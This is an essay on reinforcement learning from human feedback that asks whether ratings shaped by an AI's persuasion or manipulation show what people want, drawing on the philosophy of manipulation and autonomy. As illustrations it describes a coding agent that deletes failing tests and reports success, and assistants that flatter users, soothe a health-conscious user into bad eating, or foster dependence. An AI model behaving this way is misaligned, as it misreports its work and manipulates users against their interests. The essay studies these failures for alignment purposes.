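# Does Human Feedback Shaped by Persuasion or Manipulation Show What an AI Should Serve?

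## How human feedback trains an AI, and how the AI can influence it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers show people two answers to the same request, record which one each person prefers, and adjust the system until it tends to produce the kind of answer people prefer. After 2022, RLHF became the standard way to finish training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It is useful because people can often recognise a good answer even when they could not write down a rule for producing one.

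The people who judge an AI's answers are also affected by reading them. An answer can inform, flatter or mislead them, and many answers over many months can change what they care about. Any such effect, good or bad, is influence. Persuasion is influence through reasons, evidence or appeals. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. Any of these kinds of influence can raise a rating. A high rating may therefore reflect what the person wanted, what the AI did to the person, or both, and a developer who wants the AI to serve people has to tell these apart.

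### From a choice between two answers to an objective

*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Developers start with a language model that already writes fluent text and generate several answers to each of many prompts. People compare pairs of answers, marking one as chosen and the other as rejected. The developers then use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score highly, using the reward model's scores in place of people's judgments. They add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because the scores are reliable only for text similar to what people judged. A common variant, direct preference optimisation, has the same objective but trains the language model directly on people's choices, without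 a separate reward model.

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a person chooses A over B is a logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 2.1 and B scores 1.0. The formula then gives a 75% chance that the person chooses A. Scores of 52.1 and 51.0 would give the same chance, because only the difference of 1.1 matters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, starts from an equivalent form in which each item has a hidden strength, and its chance of winning is its share of the pair's combined strength. An answer three times as strong as its rival therefore wins three times in four. Fitting a reward model means working backward from the choices to the scores. If people choose A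 in 75 of 100 comparisons with B, the scores that best fit those choices differ by 1.1.

This calculation does not include the judges' reasons for their choices. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, the score represents whatever aspects of an answer the judges were using, on the particular answers they saw; the formula does not require human values to really be a single number. Pooling many people's choices produces one score that depends on whom the developers sampled and how they combined the labels, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), so the score is not a neutral "human preference".

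The last stage of training can turn a mild preference into near-uniform behavior. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, with scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, and β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model. Under the standard objective, the optimal model multiplies its original odds of giving A by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$. With a score gap of 1.1 and β at 0.1, that factor is about 60,000. A model that used to give A one time in a hundred would, if training fully succeeded, give it 99.8% of the time, even though one person in four preferred B. The learned objective, which is what training pushes the AI to achieve rather than what its developers intended, is to produce answers that score highly for whatever reason.

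### Raters, users and the other sources of training in 2026

Two groups supply the judgments: raters and users. Raters are paid to judge outputs under instructions, usually on requests that somebody else made. They typically see an answer briefly and do not live with its consequences. Users bring their own problems to the AI and may rate its answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. They know more about the situation and have a stake in the outcome, but they may also talk to the same assistant every day for a year, which gives it far more opportunity to change what they want.

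AI companies draw on both groups. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the crowd workers the company engages through data platforms. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) includes people's interactions with ChatGPT and with Codex, its coding agent, subject to opt-outs. However, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user gives a thumbs up or down, the company may train on the entire conversation even if the user has opted out. Anthropic also stores the whole conversation when a user gives a thumbs rating, and may train on it. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) mentions both human-preference data and user chats with the Gemini apps for the Gemini 3 Pro family.

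It is harder to establish how much of a current model's behaviour comes from these judgments. The summaries from OpenAI and Google list the kinds of data used but not their proportions. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how published methods have changed. In 2022 a single pipeline ran from human demonstrations through a reward model to reinforcement learning. By 2025 the largest share of the work in some leading systems was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the output, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. Several 2026 systems combine models trained in different domains into one. Developers also use AI feedback, where another model compares the outputs, and write principles for their models to follow. Anthropic says its later training aims at the values in a document it calls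 Claude's constitution.

Human feedback still plays a central role, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude conversations whose first two authors work at Anthropic. Outsiders can verify little of this. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process. As of 2026, no developer had released an open model with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

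When a program can check the result, the reward doesn't depend on anyone's approval, so the AI can't raise it through flattery. No program can check advice about a quarrel or a career in this way, so developers must rely on someone's judgment or on written principles. AI feedback replaces the individual rater with an AI judge, but a judge that learned from people's choices can learn to favor whatever swayed those people.

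### How a rating can come apart from what a person wants

A rating is an action, such as clicking on the left-hand answer, that depends on what a person wants and believes, including what they believe the AI did. RLHF treats the rating as a measurement of what the person wants. Sharma and colleagues give an example that shows how an AI can distort beliefs, values or actions separately. Someone is deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince them that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there, which makes their belief false but leaves their concern for wildlife intact. It might instead pressure them into holding that economic needs come before environmental protection, without misleading them about the facts. Or it might draft a public comment for them that misstates a position they still hold. A rating is like the public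 comment because it can fail to express the person's view even when the view itself is sound.

Influence on feedback can distort it by four routes, and each calls for a different repair.

A person may be wrong about what the AI did. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to get a program through its tests, and the agent deletes the tests that fail and reports success. The user gives a thumbs up. The user still wants a working program, but the rating rewards the agent for a fix it never made. If the user saw that the tests had been deleted, they would change the rating to a thumbs down, so the natural remedy is better inspection of the agent's work.

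An answer can sway a rater's judgment in the moment even when nothing in it is hidden. Raters work under time pressure and often with ambiguous instructions, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they may reward confidence in an answer that is wrong. They may also reward praise, as when a user submits a business plan and prefers an answer that calls it brilliant to one that points out that the costs exceed the income. Such feedback can teach sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or praise the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. If answers with a compliment win three in four comparisons against otherwise equal answers, the reward model will score them 1.1 points higher, just as it would if a better argument had won as often. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) warns that without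 special measures RLHF may train a model to win raters over by any available means, including flattery, authoritativeness and hiding information. Time to reflect would help here, since the user with the business plan may well choose differently the next morning.

Reflection helps less once the AI has changed what the person wants. The citizen who has come to put economic needs first will sincerely give the same answer tomorrow, and there may be no false belief or passing mood behind it. But such a change need not be harmful. A tutor who leaves a bored pupil fond of mathematics has changed what the pupil wants, and Carroll and colleagues point out that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build educational assistants and therapy chatbots at all. We therefore need some other way to distinguish the tutor from a manipulator than whether the person's wants changed.

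An AI can also distort feedback without affecting the person's mind, because its outputs determine which answers people compare. Hahm and colleagues describe a model whose good answers happen to repeat the word "AI", while its poor answers do not. Raters correctly choose the good answers, but their labels don't record why. The reward model can therefore learn to favour the word along with the quality, and further training then makes the model use it even more. The same process would promote a brand name or political slogan that appeared in the good answers but not the poor ones. Developers deliberately collect feedback on the outputs of the model being trained because, as Lambert's textbook reports, they commonly assume that these outputs give the best preference data. More careful raters would not solve the problem, since the choices were already correct. Raters would need different pairs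 to compare, including some with good answers that lack the word.

People who deliberately submit false ratings pose a different problem. A rater who hopes to tilt a chatbot towards one political party might mark down answers that they privately think are fair. According to the economics survey, ordinary reward learning can give people reasons to report strategically when their preferences differ. These raters choose to misstate what they want, and the AI has not influenced them. The remedies are audits and rules that make honest reporting worthwhile.

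### Alice and her assistant

Carroll and colleagues open with an everyday example. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and order fast food. It is unclear whether the assistant should hold to her first instruction or respect her present choice, even though it has not yet influenced her.

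In the example, the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health produced more satisfaction than continually encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes her. Alice settles into a guilt-free routine of bad eating and is truly satisfied, though she might have found this outcome horrifying when she made her first request.

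Her approval at the end would look the same under quite different histories. If the assistant had passed on a genuine test result showing that her condition had cleared up, most people would trust her later preference over her earlier one. If it had hidden a result showing that she was getting worse, her approval would rest on a false belief, and she would presumably withdraw it on learning the truth. In the hardest case, the assistant tells her every evening that she has earned a treat, until she stops caring about her diet. She knows the facts and approves, but the assistant brought about her approval. A common proposal is to serve her considered preference, meaning what she would want if she were informed, reflecting and not manipulated, but people dispute whether anyone can determine what that is. The central questions are when approval that an AI helped to produce still shows a preference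 the AI should serve, and how anyone could check a trained system's objective against that preference.

Only philosophical argument can address whether the soothing discredits Alice's later preference, and whether the earlier or the later Alice has the better claim. Measuring her satisfaction would not settle either question. Formal models can establish what a given objective rewards, such as whether an assistant scored on future satisfaction does best by changing her, and mathematical analysis can trace how a mistake in her ratings affects the trained model. Training experiments are needed to find out whether real systems learn to raise their scores by changing users. Experiments on people, preferably with a comparison group that never interacted with the AI, can test whether the preferences of people in Alice's position would change and stay changed. Records of systems in public use can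 show how often such conversations occur and how users rate them, but seldom what those users would otherwise have wanted. The practical question is whether developers could collect feedback that Alice would still endorse a month later, and answering it requires trials of other ways of asking her.

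## Philosophical arguments about when influence discredits a preference

Alice's assistant soothed her every evening until she stopped caring about her diet. There is dispute about whether the assistant manipulated her, and about whether her resulting preference is still her own, so that an AI meant to serve her should act on it. Philosophers have mostly discussed the first question in work on manipulation and the second in work on personal autonomy, and answering one does not settle the other.

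Three more users help show where the theories disagree. Each talks to an assistant rewarded in training for user approval, comes to want something new, and gives a thumbs up.

Ruth plans to put all her savings into her employer's shares. The assistant points out that if the company failed, she would lose both her job and her savings, and gives her figures she can check. She decides to spread the money across many companies.

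Owen shows the assistant his plan for a café. It calls the plan exceptional and says few people have his instinct for business. It says roughly the same about most plans. Within a week, Owen wants to quit his job and open the café.

Lena starts by asking an AI assistant to check her emails. A year later she consults it about what to cook and whether to ring her sister, and she feels uneasy deciding anything without it. It has never lied to her. She says she is glad to have it and would not go back.

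### Accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting them. A manipulator can lie, for example by inventing a visit from their mother to get a partner to clean the house, or can play on emotions or on habits of judgment such as following the crowd. Persuasion and coercion, by contrast, are open, because people usually know when someone is arguing with them or threatening them.

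On this account, manipulation does harm even when the outcome is good. Suppose a well-meaning manipulator secretly steers a man into eating better and exercising. He is healthier, but he no longer understands why he acts as he does. Susser and colleagues compare him to someone who loses a lifelong bad habit overnight and would be happy, but also confused and suspicious. The manipulation harms the way he makes decisions, though they accept that a large enough benefit could outweigh this harm.

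Klenk (2021) objects in *(Online) Manipulation* that much manipulation is open. In one of his examples, taken from the philosopher Moti Gorin, a man competes for promotion with a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness, making no secret of his aim, until she relapses and loses the promotion. Klenk also argues that if manipulation must be hidden, a car salesman's appeal to a buyer's pride is no longer manipulation once the buyer sees through it, although the salesman has done the same thing. Victims would then be partly responsible for preventing manipulation by spotting it. Susser and colleagues suspect that in most apparent cases of open manipulation, the manipulator tried to hide the strategy and failed. This reply fits the salesman better than the man seeking promotion, who succeeded without hiding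 anything.

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines manipulation as trying to make someone fall short of the ideals for belief, desire and emotion. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions should fit the situation. A vivid description of starving children is therefore innocent if the speaker wants the listener to give their suffering its proper weight. A therapist may even use conditioning if it brings a patient's desires into line with what the patient already believes. The same techniques are manipulative when the influencer uses them to try to move someone away from these ideals.

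Noggle defines the ideals by the influencer's own view, by analogy with lying. A person who asserts what he disbelieves is lying even if it turns out to be true, and a sincere flat-earther is not lying. Similarly, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear does not manipulate anyone, though Noggle adds that what he does may be worse. The rule is awkward in Owen's case, because a friend who honestly admired the café plan could ruin him without manipulating him, while a cynic who used the same words would be a manipulator, even though Owen's resulting wish would be equally ill-founded. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, nevertheless rates Noggle's account as the most significant recent attempt to clarify the concept.

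Charm is also a problem for this approach, because a charmed person need not hold any false belief or unfitting emotion. Noggle concedes this in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026). His 2025 book broadens the definition of manipulation to causing mistakes of any kind, including giving in to pressure against one's better judgment.

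Klenk's alternative looks at what the manipulator fails to care about. In his definition, M acts manipulatively towards S if and only if two things hold:

- M aims for S to do, think or feel something through some method.
- M disregards whether that method reveals to S any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, describes a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she thinks they will win her the election. On his view she is manipulating the voters, because she would have used whatever worked. He first called such influence "careless" but later changed the term to "indifferent", because manipulators often plan carefully. He does not mean the definition to condemn all manipulation. It also covers parents who get small children to bed by any method that works, and he suspects that this is often permissible.

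### Manipulation without a manipulator's intentions

Noggle's account and that of Susser and colleagues both require intention, and it is unclear whether an AI system has any. Klenk's account, in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024), does not require intention. It considers what explains the choice of a particular output. If a video site recommends the next clip because it will hold attention, and not because it shows the viewer any reason to watch, the system functions manipulatively whatever its designers intended.

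Klenk wrote there that chatbots such as ChatGPT did not yet tune their output towards goals other than predicting text. That was already untrue of chatbots trained by RLHF, which rewards answers for winning approval. Read strictly, his definition would therefore cover almost everything such a chatbot writes, including the evidence it gave Ruth. Klenk calls excessive breadth a key challenge for the view, and suggests comparing the method the influencer chose with the one it would have chosen if it had aimed to reveal reasons. The two methods are probably the same in Ruth's case, but they differ in Owen's, because an answer meant to show him his reasons would have gone through his costs.

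In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) propose four signs of manipulation instead of a single definition: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. It has intent if its behaviour can be explained as the result of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. The paper cites an earlier definition of harm, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it.

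Incentive, intent, covertness and harm are each hard to use as marks of manipulation. A system with an incentive to manipulate may never act on it because it had too little training or data, and an untrained system could in principle manipulate someone by chance. Researchers do not agree on how to measure intent. A user might not know how a system decides, how its developers trained it, or that it is operating at all, and it is unclear which kind of ignorance matters. Judging harm requires knowing what the person would have been like without the system, and "without" could mean using a rival product or none. Some researchers avoid this last problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but Carroll, Chan and their co-authors point out that this would count a program that orders mathematics exercises to help pupils learn more as manipulative.

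They also suggest that someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they meaningfully agree to it and coerced if they do not. The recovering alcoholic fits neither description. She knew what her colleague was doing and did not agree to it, but he never forced her to drink.

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney argues for holding AI-generated content to stricter standards than people ordinarily apply to each other. He proposes testing whether the content leads people away from choices they would endorse under somewhat idealised conditions. The test requires an account of what people would endorse, but not a theory of machine intention.

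### A manipulative act and a suspect preference

All these accounts describe what the influencer does. Klenk says that his definition covers manipulating someone, not being manipulated. The difference matters for feedback because a manipulator can still give someone a good reason. A voter who accepts the indifferent politician's sound argument has as good a reason for her vote as if an honest candidate had made it. Similarly, Ruth's new preference can be fully trustworthy even if the assistant would have talked her into anything that earned a thumbs up.

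In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue against Susser and colleagues that a person can be manipulated while being fully autonomous, so showing a loss of autonomy takes separate evidence. The philosopher Sarah Buss made a similar argument in 2005: manipulation typically relies on its target making a choice, so it does not take the choice away. Those who hold that manipulation undermines autonomy reply that false information still weakens people's ability to reach the ends they have chosen. Owen can freely decide to open a café and still fail to make the living he wanted from it.

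A preference can also be suspect without manipulation, as in the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour.

### When a preference is a person's own

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster uses the fable of the fox who scorns the grapes he can't reach to develop a theory of adaptive preferences, which arise when people unconsciously adjust what they want to what they can get. He distinguishes this from learning from experience and from deliberately training oneself to want what is available. He regards such training as compatible with autonomy. Reversibility helps to distinguish sour grapes from learning. If the fox wanted the grapes again once he could reach them, his contempt for them was only an adjustment. Someone who had tried the grapes and disliked them would still not want them when they were within reach. Elster also observes that if a person is free both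 to do something and not to do it, necessity cannot have shaped the wish to do it.

Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), objects that adjustment is often healthy. Children who want to fly like birds drop the wish, and are probably better off. She is troubled by people who have adjusted to deprivation, such as malnourished women in an Indian village without reliable clean water who felt no anger about their condition until a government programme told them of other possibilities. Nussbaum judges such contentment against a list of ten central capabilities that everyone should have, including bodily health, practical reason and ties to other people, so on her view the women's contentment does not show that they had enough.

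Serene Khader worries that outsiders using such a list will misread poor women's choices. A woman who eats less than her husband may be choosing sensibly if defying her household would leave her worse off. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Khader therefore calls a preference inappropriately adaptive only if it conflicts with basic flourishing, the person formed it under conditions unfavourable to flourishing, and she would probably change it under better conditions and after thinking it over. Khader considers such a preference a reason to talk with the person, and denies that it shows she is incapable of running her life.

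In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from higher-order desires about which desires to have and act on. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that craving, so when he gives in, he acts against a desire he identifies with. A willing addict has the same craving and is pleased with it. Frankfurt holds that this makes the craving the willing addict's own, however he came by it and even though he could not get rid of it if he tried.

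Alfred Mele argues that whether a value is a person's own depends partly on how she acquired it. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Ann is a philosopher who works constantly because, after years of reflection, she values philosophy above everything else. Her colleague Beth is just as able but cares about many other things. Their dean wants more publications, so he has brainwashers implant Ann's values in Beth overnight and erase any that compete with them. Beth wakes up eager to work, reflects on the change and endorses it. By Frankfurt's test, that endorsement makes her devotion as much her own as Ann's is. Mele concludes that Beth's devotion is not her own, because the brainwashers bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life and left her with values that she is practically unable to shed. In a later case, a gentle woman wakes up with the values of a killer, which makes the conclusion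 harder to reject.

Frankfurt resisted it anyway. He accepted that a manipulator might give someone a new character, and that the person would then be responsible for what she did with it. That may be defensible as a view about blame, but it helps a developer much less, because the developer wants to know whose wishes the AI is serving, and in Beth's case they seem to be the dean's.

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman argues that a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception and of influences that impair it. By 2009 Christman had changed the central question to whether she would feel alienated from the desire if she saw how it arose. Under this test, people judge the process as well as the result. Someone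 may like her new taste in music and still feel alienated from it on learning that a record company paid her friends to praise the music.

### Legitimate and illegitimate value change

Nora Ammann applies these ideas to AI in *The Value Change Problem*, a sequence of essays. She also presented the argument at a 2023 machine-learning workshop as *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. She starts by claiming that human values really do change, and that some changes are legitimate and others are not. An AI should avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones. The second requirement rules out simply holding people to what they wanted before they interacted with the AI.

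Whether a value change is legitimate here depends on how it came about, not on whether the new value is good. Ammann describes three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to instil a love of it. Finley has no opinion of jazz until a recommendation system shows Finley one jazz video after another.

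Ammann distinguishes Daniel from Elsa by how far each directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Finley falls in between, since nobody coerced him but he did not set out to change, and the system may have weakened his ability to stop. Ammann offers self-determination as a starting point rather than a complete theory. She accepts that it rules out some changes that would have turned out well, such as making everyone peaceful at the press of a button, without their involvement.

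### The three users compared

The table shows how each account applies to Ruth, Owen and Lena. The entries for accounts that require intention are based on the assumption that some planning by the assistant or its developer could count as intention.

| Account | Ruth: sound evidence | Owen: flattery | Lena: glad dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No manipulation | Manipulation, if he takes the praise for an honest assessment | Manipulation only if the process is intentional and hard for her to notice |
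| Leading someone astray | No manipulation | Manipulation, if the influencer thinks the plan poor | No manipulation, unless the influencer thinks dependence bad for her |
| Indifference to reasons | Manipulation, if winning approval alone explains the choice of evidence | Manipulation | Manipulation, if the replies serve to keep her coming back |
| Incentive, intent, covertness, harm | Incentive, but open and harmless, so persuasion | Incentive, covertness and probably harm; intent uncertain | Incentive; the other three uncertain |
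| Elster's sour grapes | Her own, through learning | No verdict, since his options have not shrunk | Suspect, if she can no longer manage alone and plays down the loss |
| Nussbaum and Khader on flourishing | No objection | No objection, unless failure would ruin him | Suspect, if she has lost practical reason or close ties |
| Frankfurt's endorsement | Her own | His own | Her own |
| Mele's bypassing test | Her own | His own, since he can still reconsider | Doubtful, if she can no longer shed the habit |
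| Christman's history test | Her own | Doubtful, once he learns that most plans get the same praise | Depends on her view of the whole year |
| Ammann's legitimacy | Legitimate | Mostly illegitimate | Mixed |

Only Klenk's account raises a doubt about Ruth's case, and that doubt is about the assistant's conduct. Her preference passes every test, so it should count as evidence of what she wants, even if developers have good reason to worry about a system that would have flattered her if flattery had worked better.

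The main disagreement about Owen is between Frankfurt and Christman. Owen wants the café and is happy to want it, which meets Frankfurt's condition. Christman asks what Owen would think after seeing the assistant praise a dozen hopeless plans in the same words. Someone could put that question to Owen, and his answer would be better evidence than his rating. His case is also easier than it looks, because flattery influences him largely by giving him a false belief about his plan. He still has his underlying wish for a decent living, which an honest look at the costs would serve. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly flattery affects people in general.

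Lena has no false belief, and perhaps no one ever exploited her. Dependence is not bad in itself, since people also rely on accountants, spouses and glasses. Whether hers is a problem depends on different facts under different accounts: whether she can still decide things alone, whether she has lost touch with her sister, whether she could give the assistant up, and what she would say if she read back through the year. Her ratings record none of these facts, so a developer who sees only the ratings cannot tell whether her dependence is a problem or is like a busy person's reliance on a good secretary.

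### Objections and replies

Outside influences help shape everyone's preferences. Ruth's caution about money may come from her father, and Lena's old habit of deciding for herself may come from a culture that values independence. If outside influence is enough to discredit a preference, then every preference is discredited. If it isn't, it seems arbitrary to discredit preferences just because the assistant influenced them.

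The accounts above do not require a person's preferences to be free of outside influence. Susser and colleagues argue that people can usually notice the influences on them, think about them and allow for them, and that hidden influence takes this ability away. Defenders of nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented that steer people towards one option, make a related argument that deliberate steering is no worse because every presentation steers people somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with an analogy. Passengers in a crowded subway carriage inevitably bump into each other, but that does not entitle one of them to shove a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview. Similarly, any answer an assistant gives will affect the user somehow, but selecting answers for that effect is a further step.

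A more radical version comes from the debate on free will. Some philosophers imagine a victim whose entire mind someone has reprogrammed, agree that the victim is not free, and argue that in a deterministic world everyone is in the same position. Even if they are right, Ruth and Owen still differ in a way that a developer can use. If the figures had favoured holding a single company's shares, the evidence would have pointed Ruth the other way, while Owen would have heard the same praise for a worse plan. That difference affects whether the new preference is any evidence of what is good for the person by their own standards.

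Beth's case shows that higher-order desires can be manipulated too, and the same problem affects the historical tests meant to improve on Frankfurt. Suppose the assistant has also taught Lena over the year that worrying about where one's desires come from is a sign of anxiety. She reads back through their conversations and calmly accepts everything in them. Christman would reply that her reflection must itself be free of distorting influence. But we can't say which influences distort reflection without the distinction between good and bad influence that the test was supposed to supply.

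One partial way out of this circle is to look for evidence that the assistant has not influenced. One can ask Lena what she wants before the process starts or after some weeks away from it, or ask similar people who never used the assistant. In their 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people about their preferences for their future preferences, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. The earlier answer is more valuable for this purpose because the system has had less chance to shape it. It may still be the wrong one to follow, since Lena may have learned something in the meantime, and whether her earlier or later view should prevail is a separate dispute. The companies that would ask these questions also have an interest in the answers, and it may be wrong to honour some of the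 reported preferences.

The charge of paternalism is harder to answer. Lena is an adult who says she is glad, and a theory that lets us dismiss her gladness could let us dismiss any preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Sarah Skwire's criticism of two economists, George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, who had described various sales practices as manipulative. In Skwire's view, they inferred manipulation from the fact that poorer people bought things the economists thought foolish, and so showed contempt for those people's decisions. It would be easy to make the same mistake with AI, for example by assuming that people who find companionship in a chatbot have been manipulated because we would not want it ourselves.

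Khader offers the best reply, which is to treat a suspect preference as a reason to ask the person more, under better conditions, and to leave her the final say. A developer who doubts Lena's preference would override her choice by refusing to help with her emails for her own good, but not by declining to use her thumbs up as training data, since she can still use the assistant as she likes. A preference can deserve respect in Lena's own life and still be weak evidence for how to train a system that will talk to millions of other people.

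Even so, if developers discount ratings like Lena's, the next version of the assistant will behave differently, and she may like it less. She has a fair complaint if nobody asked her. It would be weaker if the developer had told her how training rewarded the assistant for replies that kept her coming back, and had given her a real chance to say whether she minded.

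## Philosophical arguments about which of a person's changing preferences should count

Alice once asked her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Now that it has soothed her worries, she sincerely wants it to ignore that instruction. Even if the assistant did not manipulate her, it has to follow one wish or the other, or find another standard. People faced such conflicts long before AI, because marriage, work, illness and age also change what they want. Most of the philosophical proposals come from those cases.

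### Earlier and later selves

When Derek Parfit was young, he most wanted to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting to be one, and he did later lose the desire. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls it implausible that people should try to fulfil desires they once had and will never have again. He uses this to argue against holding both that a person's good consists in getting what she desires and that every time in her life counts equally.

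By that reasoning Alice's old instruction no longer applies, but another of Parfit's cases supports keeping it. A young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit vast estates in several years. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks to revoke it. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of the man who asks as someone else. In middle age he asks, and she refuses. Parfit thinks she is right. On his view, a person's identity over time consists in psychological connections, which can weaken, so she made her promise to an earlier self and only that self could release her from it.

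Beck (1989) argues the reverse in *Parfit and the Russians*. If the older man is a different self, the younger one had no right to give away his land, because nobody can bind someone else by a promise. The wife will also have changed in twenty years, so the promise may no longer bind her either. Likewise, the more we think of the later Alice as a different person, the less right the earlier Alice has to control her diet. If they are the same person, she is presumably free to change her mind. The case for keeping her instruction must therefore rest on something else, such as how she came to change her mind. The nobleman's ideals faded with age, whereas Alice's assistant earned reward for weakening hers.

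In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) considers someone who would prefer to be single if she married, and to be married if she stayed single. Bykvist argues that she should judge each life by how she would feel about it while leading it. Suppose that if she married, she would rate marriage 6 and single life 7, and that if she stayed single, she would rate single life 3 and marriage 5. Bykvist's approach compares the 6 with the 3, so she should marry, even though she would then wish she had stayed single. This is sensible advice for someone choosing for herself. Taken alone, however, it favours whichever life a person can be brought to like most, and the soothed Alice likes her life very much.

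L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), adds that people often cannot know in advance what they are choosing. Having a child can change a parent's core values, and she cannot know what parenthood will be like until she experiences it. Paul suggests that she ask instead whether she wants to discover who she would become. That question suits a person who expects the change. Lena only asked her assistant to check her emails, and she had no occasion to ask whether she wanted to discover how a year of relying on it would change her.

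### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes a compromise between the selves. He treats a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves, with the present self making decisions on behalf of the group. Each self $i$ values an outcome $o$ to some degree $u_i(o)$, and the present self gives each of them a weight $w_i$. In the simplest version the weights add up to 1, and the person should choose the outcome with the highest weighted average:

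$$V(o) = \sum_i w_i \, u_i(o)$$

Suppose option A is worth 10 to someone now and 2 to her later, while option B is worth 4 now and 7 later. If her present and later selves get equal weight, A scores 6 and B scores 5.5, so she should choose A. If her present self gets a weight of 0.4 and her later self 0.6, A scores 5.2 and B scores 5.8, so she should choose B. B scores higher whenever her present self's weight is below 5/11, or about 45%.

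Much therefore depends on the weights given to different selves. Pettigrew thinks rationality hardly constrains these weights, and the constraints he does find are closer to moral ones. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) argues that the present self owes every other self at least some weight, unless that self's values are morally abhorrent. It may owe more to selves whom the decision will affect most, or to a past self who made sacrifices. In one of his examples, Blandine spent years practising music in order to join a band, but two weeks before a band invites her, she loses interest and decides to study physics. Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give her former ambition some weight, because her earlier selves' hard work also helped her get into university. He also thinks people may, but need not, give less weight to a future self whose values seem alien to them.

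It is much less clear what weight a self produced by manipulation should get. In another example, Pettigrew values a child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but knows that if he adopted a child he would come to value parenthood at 128. If his present self gets three-quarters of the weight, parenthood scores 38 and the child-free life scores 12, so he should adopt. With those weights, any later value above 24 would have favoured adopting. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to cause such a change. The new parent loves the child and, when he learns what the government did, says he is glad. The calculation gives the same result as it would for a parent who chose freely.

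The exception for abhorrent values does not help, because loving a child and enjoying fast food are not abhorrent. We also can't rely on the person to discount the new self, because once the change has happened, the new self sets the weights, and people usually favour their present selves. Pettigrew's book comes close to the problem when it discusses a lifelong atheist who wants a priest on his deathbed. Pettigrew wonders whether fear might be an impermissible way to form a preference, as a knock on the head or a drug might be. He leaves the question open because his argument there doesn't depend on the answer.

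Adding a rule that manipulated selves get no weight would require a theory of manipulation, and philosophers disagree about that too. The rule would also discount too much, because Pettigrew's weights apply to whole selves and manipulation usually affects only some of what a person wants. The soothed Alice still cares about her family and her work, and the assistant did not shape those concerns. It would make more sense to discount only her new indifference to her diet.

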